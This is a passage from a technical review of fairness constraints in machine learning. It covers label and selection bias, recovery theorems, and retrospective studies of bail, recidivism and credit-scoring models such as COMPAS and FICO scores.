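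Dutta and colleagues then prove that there is always an "ideal" pair of distributions for the disadvantaged group on which the equal-recall rule is also the most accurate. They construct this pair by keeping the distribution of qualified members and shifting the distribution of unqualified members until the two are as easy to tell apart as in the advantaged group. In the example, the average score of unqualified members moves from 1 to 0. The same equal-recall threshold of 2 is then the best possible, and its error rate is 2.3% instead of 9.1% only because it is measured on a different population.

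The proof does not show that the actual population resembles the ideal one. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal distributions are not unique. In this example, averages of −2 and 6 with twice the spread would work equally well. They suggest choosing the ideal distributions closest to the observed ones, but this convention provides no evidence about anyone's ability. Unfair rules are also optimal for some imaginary population. For example, a threshold of 3 would be the most accurate if the averages were 1 and 5. The case for the equal-recall rule therefore depends on assuming that the groups are equally separable in the construct space.

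Their condition for when new features help does not need that assumption. A new feature raises a group's separability if and only if it carries information about the label that the existing features lack. Suppose the designer gives the disadvantaged group a second test, on which unqualified members average 1 and qualified members average 2. The group's C rises from 1.125 to 1.25. The lowest possible error falls from 6.7% to 5.7%, and the error with equal recall falls from 9.1% to 7.3%, so the loss from the constraint shrinks from 2.4 percentage points to 1.6.

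### Simulated errors in the labels

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, focus on bias in the labels. They criticize researchers for blaming a model's unfairness on biased labels but then scoring the fairer model against those same labels. To score models against correct labels instead, they simulated data with both a correct and a biased label for each person.

One set of simulations used entirely synthetic data in which the correct labels were independent of group membership. Some labels were then changed in a way that depended on the group, and the frequency of these changes varied. Another set used the Florida records from the COMPAS debate, treating the recorded reoffending as correct and adding biased labels to it. Because the groups in those records have different base rates, the simulations also included a version with people removed until the rates were equal.

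Wick and colleagues trained a standard model and three fairer ones on the biased labels. One penalized unequal selection rates in the training data. Another used "reweighing", which gives more weight to people whose combination of group and label is rarer than it would be if the two were independent. The third, which they introduced, applied the same penalty as the first, but to a separate set of people without labels. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and averaged the results over ten runs.

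When Wick and colleagues scored the models, the fairer ones sometimes did worse than the standard one on the biased labels but did better on the correct labels, and their lead grew as the labels became more biased. But this result requires equal base rates. In the COMPAS records with the original base rates, the fairness methods at first lowered performance even on the correct labels, and raised it only once the researchers had added enough bias.

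Wick and colleagues also simulated selection bias by making people with a positive label less likely to belong to the protected group in the training data. The standard model was unfair to the protected group. The penalty on training data and the reweighing both overcorrected and were unfair to the other group. Both kinds of unfairness reduced performance, whichever labels the researchers used for scoring. The penalty on people without labels kept selection rates almost equal, because the researchers assumed that those people were a fair sample of the population.

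NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, published the reviews. One reviewer objected that all the experiments used synthetic data and that it was unclear how anyone would obtain the fair sample. The COMPAS experiments in the published version only partly meet the first objection, because they use data on real people but the bias is still artificial. Another reviewer worried that Wick and colleagues were attacking a straw man, because careful researchers already knew that a trade-off measured on biased labels might not exist on correct ones. After reading their response, this reviewer accepted that the field might be more confused than the review had suggested, and raised the paper's score.

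Wick and colleagues concede that their argument can look circular, since they assume that the truth is fair and then find that fairness brings a model closer to it. They correctly reply that the result is not automatic, because a model that guesses at random is fair but inaccurate. However, the COMPAS results with unequal base rates show that their findings depend heavily on the assumption. Wick and colleagues say that readers should reject their conclusions wherever the assumption does not hold.

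### Recovering the best rule from biased records

Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under certain conditions, the most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity on biased data is also the most accurate rule for the true population. Finding this rule does not require knowing how large the bias is.

In their model, the data on group A are accurate, while the data on a disadvantaged group B are distorted in two ways. First, some records are removed, at rates that may differ between positive and negative outcomes. Then some of the remaining positive records are mislabeled as negative. Both distortions occur at random among people with the same outcome, whatever their other features.

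The figures in one of Blum and Stangl's illustrations work well for a lending example. Suppose each group has 900 applicants, half of whom are good prospects on paper. Two thirds of the good prospects would repay, and so would one third of the others. The best rule approves all good prospects. Now suppose the lender's records are missing two thirds of the repayers in group B.

| Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Repayers in the records |
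|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, good prospects | 300 | 150 | 300 |
| Group A, others | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| Group B, good prospects | 300 | 150 | 100 |
| Group B, others | 150 | 300 | 50 |

Among group B's good prospects, the records now contain 100 repayers and 150 defaulters. A model that minimises prediction errors on these records will therefore reject everyone in group B.

Equal opportunity requires equal recall in both groups, which prevents the lender from refusing everyone in group B. That would reduce group B's recall to zero, so the lender would have to refuse everyone in group A too. Refusing both groups would produce 600 errors in the records, compared with 500 for the best rule. The best rule satisfies the constraint even in the records. They are missing the same proportion of repayers among group B's good prospects as among its other applicants, so the rule's recall in group B is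 the same in the records (100/150) as in the population (300/450), and the same as in group A.

| Rule | Errors in the records (1,500 people) | Errors in the population (1,800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint: approve group A's good prospects only | 450 (30%) | 750 (42%) |
| Equal opportunity: approve good prospects in both groups | 500 (33%) | 600 (33%) |

An analyst with only the records would report that the fairness constraint raised the error rate by three percentage points, although it lowered the error rate in the population by more than eight.

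The theorem requires group A to be large enough, and outcomes predictable enough, for the accurate data on A to outweigh the distorted data on B. Let r be group B's share of the population, and η the chance that a person's outcome differs from the best rule's prediction. Let β₁ and β₀ be the shares of group B's positive and negative records that survive, and ν the share of surviving positive records that receive a negative label. The conditions are

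(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₁(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₀] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − ηβ₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The best rule makes fewer errors on the biased records than refusing everyone if the first condition holds, and fewer than approving everyone if the second holds. In the lending example, η and β₁ are both 1/3, β₀ is 1 and ν is 0, so both conditions hold as long as group B makes up less than three quarters of the population. Both conditions hold, however severe the bias, if group B is at most a third of the population and η is below 1/4.

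Reweighing the records works against either distortion alone but can fail when both occur. Suppose group B has 200 people who would repay and 600 who would not, and the features predict this perfectly. The records omit 400 of the 600 defaulters and mislabel half of the repayers. They now show 100 repayers among 400 people, the same 25% as before, so reweighing to match group A changes nothing. Half of the true repayers are labeled as defaulters, so approving them all and refusing them all fit the records equally well. An equal opportunity constraint still leads to the best rule.

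Blum and Stangl's result also depends on strong assumptions about the true population. It requires the best rule to select the same share of each group and to be wrong equally often in each, so the base rates must be equal. If only a quarter of group B were good prospects in the lending example, the best rule would have a recall of 67% in group A and 40% in group B. Equal opportunity would then exclude this rule even if the records were perfect. Blum and Stangl accept that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but cite evidence that they are plausible in others. For example, groups may commit some offences at similar rates even though police arrest one group for them far more often.

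### Looser assumptions

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, showed that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient in Blum and Stangl's setting. Their proof follows what the distortions do to each person's risk score. If p is the true probability of a positive outcome for someone in group B, the probability in the biased data is

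(1 − ν)p / [(1 − c)p + c], where c = β₀/β₁.

For group B's good prospects in the lending example, c is 3, and the formula turns a true probability of 67% into 40%. The distorted probability always rises with the true one, so the bias changes the scores but not anyone's rank within the group. As the previous section explained, the best way to satisfy equal opportunity is to apply a threshold to each group's scores. A threshold on the distorted scores selects the same people as some threshold on the true ones, and the inequalities ensure that the constraint leads to the right threshold.

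This approach relaxes some of Blum and Stangl's assumptions. The chance that an outcome differs from the best rule's prediction may vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a limit that is itself less than one half and the groups still have equal base rates. The theorem also applies, for any distribution of risk, to a model that may decline to predict outcomes for people whose risk is near one half. If the best model of this kind satisfies equal opportunity among the people it classifies, the constrained model trained on biased data will make the same decisions about those people.

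Their most general version covers any distribution and any type of model, but allows much less bias. The best model must satisfy equal opportunity and must remain the best when the data change slightly. If it remains the best under changes of up to 5%, the survival rates of positive and negative records in group B must be within about 5% of each other. In the lending example, one rate was a third of the other. Sharma and Deshpande also find that recovery can become impossible when data pass through the same distortions enough times.

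### Matching the constraint to the bias

Equal opportunity succeeds in these models because randomly losing or mislabelling positive records does not change recall. Equalized odds also works when records are missing, but Blum and Stangl show that it fails when labels are wrong. If features predict outcomes perfectly, the best rule has a false positive rate of zero in group A. In group B, some of the qualified people it selects are wrongly labelled negative and count as false positives, so the rule appears to violate equalized odds.

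Statistical parity does not produce the best rule when records are missing. In the lending example, the best rule approves 50% of applicants in group A but 42% of the group B applicants in the records, because many group B repayers are missing from them. The most accurate way to equalize the rates in the records is to reject 75 of the 450 good prospects in group A. The lender then makes 625 errors in the population, more than the 600 it would make with the best rule but fewer than the 750 it would make without a constraint.

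In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2023) generalise this point. They assume a "fair world" that satisfies some fairness criterion and a process that biases the data from it, then ask whether enforcing the same criterion on the biased data recovers the fair world. Statistical parity can recover it when the labels are biased. Changing labels leaves people's features unchanged, so a given model selects the same share of each group in the biased data as in the fair world.

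Selection bias changes who is in the data, so it also changes the disparity that a correct model shows. In the lending example, a model that correctly predicted every applicant's chance of repaying would average 50% for group A but 47% for the people left in group B's records. Closing this gap makes the model wrong. Favier and colleagues proved that if the fair world has no disparity and selection bias works against only one group, the true probabilities will show a disparity in the biased data, unless the features carry no information about the outcome. This explains why two of the methods that Wick and colleagues tested overcorrected. The method that measured selection rates on a fair sample avoided the problem.

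The theorists disagree about some of these cases. Blum and Stangl report that statistical parity also fails when records are mislabelled, which is hard to reconcile with Favier and colleagues' argument that label bias leaves selection rates unchanged. Sharma and Deshpande's conditions for statistical parity support Favier and colleagues on mislabelled records. But the conditions also hold in an example with missing records where Blum and Stangl showed that parity must fail. The conditions can be right about such cases only if the selection rates are calculated from the full population, not from the surviving records.

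Designers who want to choose the right constraint therefore need to know both what the fair world is like and how the data became biased. Data can rule out some combinations. Favier and colleagues give an invented example of candidates with different degrees:

| Degree | Men with a positive label | Women with a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
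| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |

Either men and women do not deserve positive labels equally often overall, or the labels became biased in some way other than random changes among people of the same sex who deserved the same label. If the only changes were random ones of this kind, no man's label can have changed, because no man with a bachelor's degree has a positive label and every man with a doctorate does. In that case, 71% of men deserved a positive label, but the women's labels are compatible only with a share between 27% and 41%.

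The table fits the assumption that men and women with the same degree deserve a positive label equally often. At each degree level, the women's rate of positive labels is two thirds of the men's, as it would be if one in three deserving women had received a negative label by mistake. Under this assumption, selection rates would still differ in the fair world because fewer of the women have advanced degrees, so enforcing statistical parity would not reproduce that world.

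Several explanations may fit the same data. In another of Favier and colleagues' invented datasets, the share of deserving candidates, assumed equal across groups, could be anywhere from one third to two thirds. They conclude that one cannot determine the right thresholds from the data without outside information. Reweighing should in theory correct a certain kind of selection bias, but it performed worse than expected against selection bias in their simulations, for reasons they could not fully explain. Legast, Fouss and Calders added controlled bias to real datasets that showed little discrimination, and found that characteristics of a dataset other than its bias also affect how well such methods work.

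### Real people with two labels

To test the argument without simulated bias, researchers need two labels for the same people, one more trustworthy than the other. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, created such a dataset from real students' records. The more trustworthy label is based on how the students did at school. The biased label is a guess by people who saw information about the students after being primed to be biased against male students. In *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), Lenders and Calders explain that simulated data are unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions.

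In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used data on 856 of these students to compare methods for making models fairer. They trained each model on the guesses, varied the strength of the fairness adjustment and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. The fairer models were less accurate when scored against other guesses, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate when scored against the students' actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results, so an analyst who had only the biased guesses would have chosen the wrong method.

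*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reports a similar reversal on the same students. In its method, the designer writes down assumptions about how the labels became biased, and the model uses them to infer the correct labels, without forcing selection rates to be equal. This method had a higher F1 score on the actual results than other fairness methods, although those methods appeared better on the biased labels. It also came close to reproducing the disparity between the groups in the actual results, which enforcing equal selection rates would have removed. It did worse than a model trained on the actual results, probably because the labels contained other biases that the assumptions left out.

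These experiments show that the reversal can occur with human judgments about real people, but not how often it occurs in courts or banks. The researchers induced the bias and knew which group it would harm, and the dataset is small. Defrance and colleagues note that datasets with two labels are rare and some bias probably remains in the students' actual results.

### The choice of labels for scoring

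Critics can object that these theorists assume what they need to prove. Blum and Stangl's theorem requires that the best rule for the true population satisfy equal opportunity, and Wick and colleagues get their clearest results from populations with equal base rates. If the groups really differ, a constraint can reduce accuracy even on perfect labels, as it did in the COMPAS simulations with little added bias.

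The theorists can reply that scoring a model on recorded labels also requires an assumption. An analyst who concludes that a model predicts the real outcome less accurately because it predicts the records less accurately must assume that the records are equally reliable for every group, or at least not biased enough to change the result. Even if unstated, this assumption may be wrong, and it needs evidence as much as the assumption of equal base rates does.

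A designer can calculate how much label bias would reverse a result. In the previous section's programme with 300 places, each swap replaced someone with a risk of 0.5 with someone from group B with a recorded risk of 0.4. If the records miss a share ν of group B's true outcomes, the second person's true risk is 0.4/(1 − ν), so the swaps add correct selections once ν is above 20%. When the next people in group B have a recorded risk of only 0.1, the records would have to miss more than 80% of the group's outcomes. A small measured loss is therefore much easier to attribute to faulty labels than a large one. If the records instead overstate the risk in group B, as arrest data may for a heavily policed group, adding its members to the programme loses more correct selections than the measured loss.

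## Retrospective studies of bail and recidivism prediction

Researchers estimate the effect of a fairness constraint in criminal justice by taking past defendants whose later arrests or missed court dates are on record and comparing the mistakes a rule would have made with and without the constraint. Courts have no second, more trustworthy label like the one Lenders and Calders had for their students. The studies' conclusions range from a 9% rise in violent crime to no real loss. Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers keep the number of detentions fixed, which baseline they choose and how far they trust arrest records.

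### Broward County with a fixed number of detentions

Corbett-Davies and colleagues took their data from ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. They kept Black and white defendants who had received a COMPAS score within 30 days of their arrest, and left out arrests for ordinary traffic crimes. Defendants counted as reoffenders if police arrested them for a violent crime within two years, and as non-reoffenders if they spent at least two years outside custody without such an arrest. These criteria left 3,377 defendants.

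COMPAS was not designed specifically for Broward County, so the researchers trained their own model on every available feature except race. It had an AUC of 0.75 on new cases, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS, and adding race did not improve it. Every rule they tested detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS scored 5 or more out of 10. They set the thresholds on 70% of the data, measured the results on the other 30%, and averaged them over 100 random splits.

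Besides statistical parity and predictive equality, they tested conditional statistical parity, which requires equal detention rates across groups only among defendants who are alike in some legitimate respect. They used the number of prior convictions, grouped as none, one or two, three or four, and five or more. The choice matters because treating every feature as legitimate would remove the constraint entirely.

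| Constraint | Detainees who are low risk | Rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that the best unconstrained rule would release the person. Since the number of detentions is fixed, detaining a low-risk person means releasing someone riskier.

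The unconstrained rule, with its single threshold, detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. To satisfy statistical parity, the court would have to release a quarter of the Black defendants it would otherwise detain and detain two thirds more white defendants. Conditional parity requires fewer of these changes because it allows differences in detention that result from differences in prior convictions.

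The increases in the table are relative. If 10 in 100 released defendants would commit a violent crime under the best rule, a 9% rise brings the number to about 11. Under statistical parity, 17% of detainees, or 5% of all defendants, are detained in place of higher-risk people who are released. For these exchanges to raise violent crime by 9%, the average difference in risk between a person released and the person detained instead must be about 1.2 times the rate of violent crime among released defendants. With a rate of 10%, that would be 12 percentage points. The loss is noticeable because the people exchanged differ this much in risk, rather than being nearly tied at the cutoff.

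The model behind these estimates had little information about each defendant, and the published averages include no measure of variation between splits. The data may also overstate how many people reoffend. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica applied a two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but failed to apply it to those who did. People who received their scores too late for a two-year follow-up therefore appear in the data only if they reoffended. Correcting the mistake lowers the two-year reoffending rate for all crimes from 45.1% to 36.2%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' description of their sample suggests that it may have the same flaw. The flaw probably affects their percentages less than it affects the underlying crime rate, because it inflates crime under both the constrained and unconstrained rules. Barenstein found that correcting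 ProPublica's data hardly changed error rates or overall accuracy.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also note that race-specific thresholds would probably trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that US courts apply under the Equal Protection Clause. They suggest other ways to reduce the harm from false positives: collecting better data, raising the threshold so that fewer people of any race go to jail, or replacing jail with community supervision.

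### New York City with judges as the baseline

The Broward estimates compare a constrained algorithm with the best unconstrained one, which no court was using. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) instead uses as its baseline the decisions of New York City judges in several hundred thousand cases from 2008 to 2013. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the main outcome was failure to appear, which the paper calls "crime" for short.

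Nobody knows whether the defendants whom judges jailed would have returned to court. The researchers worked around this by comparing judges who received cases almost at random but released defendants at different rates. They started with the defendants released by lenient judges, because their outcomes were known. From this group, the algorithm jailed the people it rated riskiest until the release rate matched that of a stricter judge. This test doesn't require guessing missing outcomes, and the algorithm prevented more failures to appear than the stricter judges did.

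A simulation for the whole city requires assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers assumed that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, and then checked how the gains would shrink if they were riskier than their records suggested. With the same number of people in jail as under the judges, the algorithm reduced failures to appear by 24.7%. The reduction was almost the same when the algorithm also had to match the racial make-up of the judges' jail population, and about 23% when it had to release the same share of each racial group.

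A court that replaced its judges' decisions with the constrained algorithm could therefore have had both fewer failures to appear and equal release rates. In the earlier sketch, the judges were at point E, well below the frontier. The constraint still raised failures to appear by about 2% compared with the unconstrained algorithm. The comparable figure from Broward County was 9%, for the same criterion but with violent crime as the outcome. The larger gain over the judges comes from better prediction and would be available without the constraint. It also assumes that judges would follow the algorithm's advice.

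### A parity model that rates almost everyone low risk

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reject the idea that fairer predictions lead to more crime. They present two sets of results about COMPAS, one on racial bias in the scores and one on the accuracy of models that satisfy a fairness constraint.

For the first, they used 60,789 COMPAS scores, a third each for reoffending, violence and failure to appear. They compared Black people with otherwise similar people of other races by weighting, by matching and with a causal forest, a machine-learning method. They conclude that being Black raises a person's score by 12% to 19%, and say they controlled for criminal history, among other things. The variables they list include age, sex, marital status, and legal and custody status, but no count of past arrests or convictions, so some of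 the estimated effect may reflect differences in criminal records.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also found that a standard model trained on the scores widened the racial gap. In the original data, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk rating, and in the model's predictions they were 2.66 times as likely. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai attribute this amplification to biased arrest data, but it can also occur with perfect data, because turning accurate probabilities into yes-or-no predictions can exaggerate a difference between groups. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another are high risk, and a model knows only which group each person belongs to. Its most accurate predictions would label everyone in the first group high risk and nobody in the second.

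To make the predictions fairer, they trained a series of models with different weights on the data and chose the one whose selection rates were closest to equal. Accuracy fell from 76.0% to 52.5% for Black people and from 81.9% to 78.2% for others, relative losses of 30.93% and 4.51%. According to the appendix, the model's target was COMPAS's own score, split into high and low, so these figures measure agreement with COMPAS. They do not measure how well the model predicts crime or even arrest, because the dataset does not record who reoffended. The fairer model agreed with COMPAS much less often about Black people, as would be expected of a model designed to remove a racial gap in COMPAS's ratings.

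Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then tested the same models on follow-up records of who reoffended within two years. They report that false negatives among Black people fell from 63 to 2 while false positives rose from 107 to 250. The meaning of these figures depends on whether "positive" stands for high risk or low risk, and the article uses both definitions. In the methods section, positive means high risk, but in the conclusion, false positives are high-risk people whom the model mistakenly predicts to be low risk.

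The totals in the appendix show that "positive" means low risk, and the following table uses that meaning. On this reading, 42% of the Black people and 29% of the others reoffended, or 35% overall, which is close to Barenstein's corrected rate of 36.2%. It also matches the article's finding that COMPAS rates Black people high risk more often. If "positive" meant high risk, 58% of the Black people and 71% of the others would have reoffended, and the fairer model would have rated 1,221 of the 1,244 people high risk.

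| Prediction and outcome | Black people, standard model | Black people, parity model | Others, standard model | Others, parity model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffended | 155 | 12 | 55 | 8 |
| High risk, did not reoffend | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 296 | 357 | 417 | 443 |

On the first reading, the constraint would have more than doubled the number of Black people wrongly rated high risk, and the argument for it would fail. On the second, it nearly eliminates these errors, but only because the model rates hardly anyone high risk. High-risk ratings fall from 218 to 14 among Black people and from 82 to 9 among others, which makes the two groups' selection rates almost equal by bringing both close to zero.

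The parity model identifies 20 of the 441 people who reoffended, compared with 210 for the standard model, and makes 87 fewer false alarms. Its overall accuracy is 65.9%, down from 74.2%, while rating everybody low risk would be right 64.5% of the time. A court might accept missing more reoffenders to reduce false alarms if it thought wrongful detention was much worse than a missed reoffender, but it could get a similar result by raising the standard model's threshold. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai changed both the number of high-risk ratings and the balance between groups, so we cannot tell from their tables how much of the loss comes from parity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping detentions at 30%.

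Their results for equalized odds support their thesis better, although they describe them as equivalent. On the same reading of the appendix, the constraint reduced false alarms from 141 to 39 and raised missed reoffenders from 151 to 261, while overall accuracy fell only from 76.5% to 75.9%. But the number of high-risk ratings again fell by about half, from 431 to 219. The model also did not fully satisfy the constraint on these data, since it identified 49% of Black reoffenders and 28% of other reoffenders.

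The baseline is uncertain as well. The standard model in the equalized odds test rated 431 people high-risk, while the one in the parity test rated 300 high-risk in a group of the same size and make-up. The article also reports results for Hispanic people, but the group labeled Hispanic contains 731 of the 1,244 people in the test. Only 623 people in the test were not Black, so the group must include at least 108 Black people, and its results are weak evidence about Hispanic people specifically.

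In 2021, the US National Institute of Justice ran a contest to predict which people on parole in Georgia would reoffend. For the fairness prizes, it multiplied a measure of accuracy by one minus the gap between Black and white false positive rates, counting a prediction as positive if the probability was at least 50%. Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score in the NIJ recidivism forecasting challenge*, found that capping every probability just below 50% did as well as or better than more sophisticated methods. With the cap, no prediction counts as positive, so both false positive rates are zero. The cap reduces accuracy only slightly because only 29% of the people reoffended in the first year, and few had a predicted risk above 50%.

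### The argument that arrests are the wrong measure

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that the fairer models look less accurate, but argue that the loss is an artefact of label bias in arrest records. Courts deciding on bail or parole usually want to know about violent crime, whereas COMPAS predicts any new misdemeanour or felony within two years, and researchers test it against arrest records.

They also claim that anyone who believes COMPAS is biased against Black people as a measure of reoffending should expect that a fairness constraint will not reduce its accuracy at predicting reoffending. This does not follow, because a constraint can correct a bias, fall short, or overshoot, depending on how large the bias is. The follow-up records cannot show which of these happens, because they too count arrests. ProPublica defined reoffending as an arrest that involved fingerprinting and a criminal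 charge.

The argument therefore needs evidence on how far arrests depart from offending, and the evidence differs between minor and violent crime.

The evidence that arrest data misrepresent racial differences in offending is strongest for drugs. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite survey data in which Black people make up an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of people arrested for drug offences. On these figures, a Black drug user is nearly three times as likely to be arrested as another drug user, though differences in how often or how visibly the groups use drugs could contribute to the gap. The article also cites estimates that Black and white people use marijuana at the same rate but that police arrest Black people for possession about twice as often.

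Studies of arrest decisions have produced similar findings. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Kochel, Wilson and Mastrofski found that police were consistently more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. Lantz and Wenger (2020) compared people who had committed a crime together, so that the offence was the same. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite their work for an estimate that police are more than twice as likely to arrest a Black person as a white person for an offence.

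The article's evidence on violent crime is weaker. It cites research by DeAngelo, Gittings and Pena (2018), among others, as showing that Black people do not commit more violent crime than white people once researchers control for social conditions, neighbourhood crime rates and policing. But a risk score estimates how likely a person is to commit a crime in the conditions they live in. Two groups can have different rates of violence because one is poorer, even if race itself makes no difference.

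The article also says that Black people have a higher arrest rate for violent crime but a lower conviction rate. The conviction figures it cites are shares of the total. In 2006, 39% of the people state courts convicted of violent felonies were Black and 58% were white. Black people make up about 13% of the US population, so 39% is roughly three times their share. These figures do not support the idea that arrests create the whole difference, though they also do not show that the convictions were fair.

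Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods could make arrest data understate the risk of white defendants. They consider this less of a problem for serious crime, because police and victims are less likely to overlook it. They cite Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), who report that the racial distribution of people arrested for violent offences is consistent with victims' accounts of offenders and with surveys in which people report their own offending.

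Bias can also enter through the features. Skeem and Lowenkamp studied a risk score used in federal probation and attributed 66% of the gap in average scores between Black and white people to criminal history, which they did not regard as a proxy for race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object that a criminal history is partly a record of past policing. If police arrest Black people more readily for minor crimes, a Black defendant with three past arrests may have committed fewer offences than a white defendant with three.

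This objection applies even to a calibrated score. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants with a COMPAS score of 7 were later arrested for some crime, so that score predicted arrests about equally well for both groups. But if the later arrests overstate Black offending in the same way as the earlier ones, the two errors can cancel out and make the score look fair.

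### Would parity correct the error?

In Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's test data, 42% of Black people and 29% of others were arrested again. For the true reoffending rates to be equal, arrests would have to miss about a third of reoffenders who are not Black, assuming they captured every Black reoffender. The estimates for drug arrests suggest that an error of this size is possible for minor offences. Skeem and Lowenkamp's evidence makes it much less likely for violent offences. The recorded arrests cover both kinds of offence, so the true gap in reoffending is probably smaller than the recorded one, but these data do not establish that it is zero.

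The kind of error in the records matters as much as its size. If police overlook offences by white people, the records understate the risk of white defendants, and a court that wants to prevent crime should detain more of them. If police arrest Black people who have done nothing wrong, the court should detain fewer Black defendants. A parity constraint with a fixed number of detentions does both. The parity model in Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's test instead reduces the number of high-risk ratings in both groups, from 82 to 9 among people who are not Black, but undetected crime by white people would justify more high-risk ratings for them.

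That model would be as accurate as the standard model for Black people only if false arrests were common. It gives a low-risk rating to 204 more Black people than the standard model does, of whom 143 had a new arrest and 61 did not. If wrong low-risk ratings and wrong high-risk ratings count equally, at least 41 of those 143 people, or 29%, would have to have been arrested without having reoffended. The share would have to be higher if some of the other 61 had committed crimes that police missed.

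Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make a better argument when they say that many arrests are for conduct that should not matter to a bail decision. A person likely to be arrested for drug possession may pose no danger to anyone, and a model that stops flagging such people gets worse at predicting arrests but not at predicting danger. But this is a reason to predict violent crime instead of all crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues did so and still found that parity increased violent crime, at least as measured by arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that arrests for violent crime are rare and therefore hard to predict from small samples, which is a real difficulty but not a reason to impose parity.

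Label bias could also reverse the Broward estimate if it were large enough. Suppose the Black defendants whom parity would release have an average recorded risk of 30%, and the white defendants it would detain instead have an average of 18%. These numbers are invented, but the 12-point gap follows from the 9% increase if a tenth of released defendants commit violent crimes. If arrests recorded all the violent crimes of those Black defendants, they would have to miss more than 40% of those committed by the white defendants for the exchange to prevent more crime than it allowed. Equal under-recording in both groups would not change the result.

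A court with good evidence about the size of the error could correct it without parity by adjusting the risk estimates for each group and applying a single threshold to the adjusted figures. Detention rates would then be equal only if the two groups had the same share of people above the threshold, which is close to the recovery theorems' assumption of equal base rates. The adjustment might remove much of the gap between 40% and 18% if the label includes drug arrests, but the available evidence supports a much smaller adjustment for violent arrests.

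## Retrospective studies of credit scoring

A missed loan payment is a more reliable label than an arrest, because it depends less on an official's discretion. It also costs the lender a measurable amount of money, so researchers can express the loss from a fairness constraint in money. But lenders observe repayment only from people they approved, and some researchers use the lender's past decision as the label instead. Estimates of the loss range from about one point of AUC to more than half of a lender's profit.

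### AUC, approvals and profit

Credit researchers usually treat repayment as the positive outcome, so a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults. A lender can judge a model by its AUC, how many people it can approve without exceeding a given default rate, or profit.

These measures can diverge because the AUC depends on how the model ranks all applicants, while a lender's results depend only on which applicants fall on each side of the cutoff. Suppose a model sorts 400 applicants into four bands, from safest to riskiest.

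| Band | Repay | Default |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 5 |
| B | 90 | 10 |
| C | 85 | 15 |
| D | 50 | 50 |

This model has an AUC of 0.77. A second model differs only in ranking band C above band B, which lowers the AUC to 0.75. Now take two lenders that each earn €10 on a repaid loan:

- One loses €50 on a default. It profits from any band in which more than 83% repay, so it approves A, B and C. Both models select the same 300 people, and the profit is €1,200 either way.
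- The other loses €70 on a default. It needs a repayment rate above 87.5%, so it approves only the top two bands. With the first model it lends to A and B and earns 185 × 10 − 15 × 70 = €800. With the second it lends to A and C and earns 180 × 10 − 20 × 70 = €400.

The same two-point fall in AUC leaves one lender's profit unchanged and halves the other's. Its effect on the number of approvals also depends on the default rate a lender tolerates. At 10%, a lender can approve 300 people with either model, but at 7.5% it can approve 200 with the first model and 133 with the second.

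### Profit under four rules for FICO scores

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to estimate lost profit. They counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Their hypothetical lender breaks even on people with an 82% chance of avoiding default, which corresponds to a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime loans. The lender therefore loses as much by lending to one defaulter as by turning away 4.6 people who would have repaid.

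| Rule | Share of maximum profit | Loss relative to a single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold for everyone | 99.3% | none |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | 6.5% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% | 19.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% | 29.7% |

The maximum comes from using a different threshold for each racial group, set at the score where 82% of people in that group with that score do not default. US law does not allow lenders to base decisions on race, so the single threshold is the more realistic baseline. But the three constrained rules also use race, so their results show what each criterion would cost a lender that was allowed to do so.

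Equalized odds costs the lender much more than equal opportunity because the scores predict default less well for minority groups. To equalize both error rates, the lender has to classify every group as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict, partly by approving people between two score thresholds at random with a fixed probability. Equal opportunity equalizes only recall, so the lender keeps the benefit of more accurate scores for white applicants. Statistical parity goes further than equal opportunity and makes loans easier to get for Black people who would repay than for white people who would repay.

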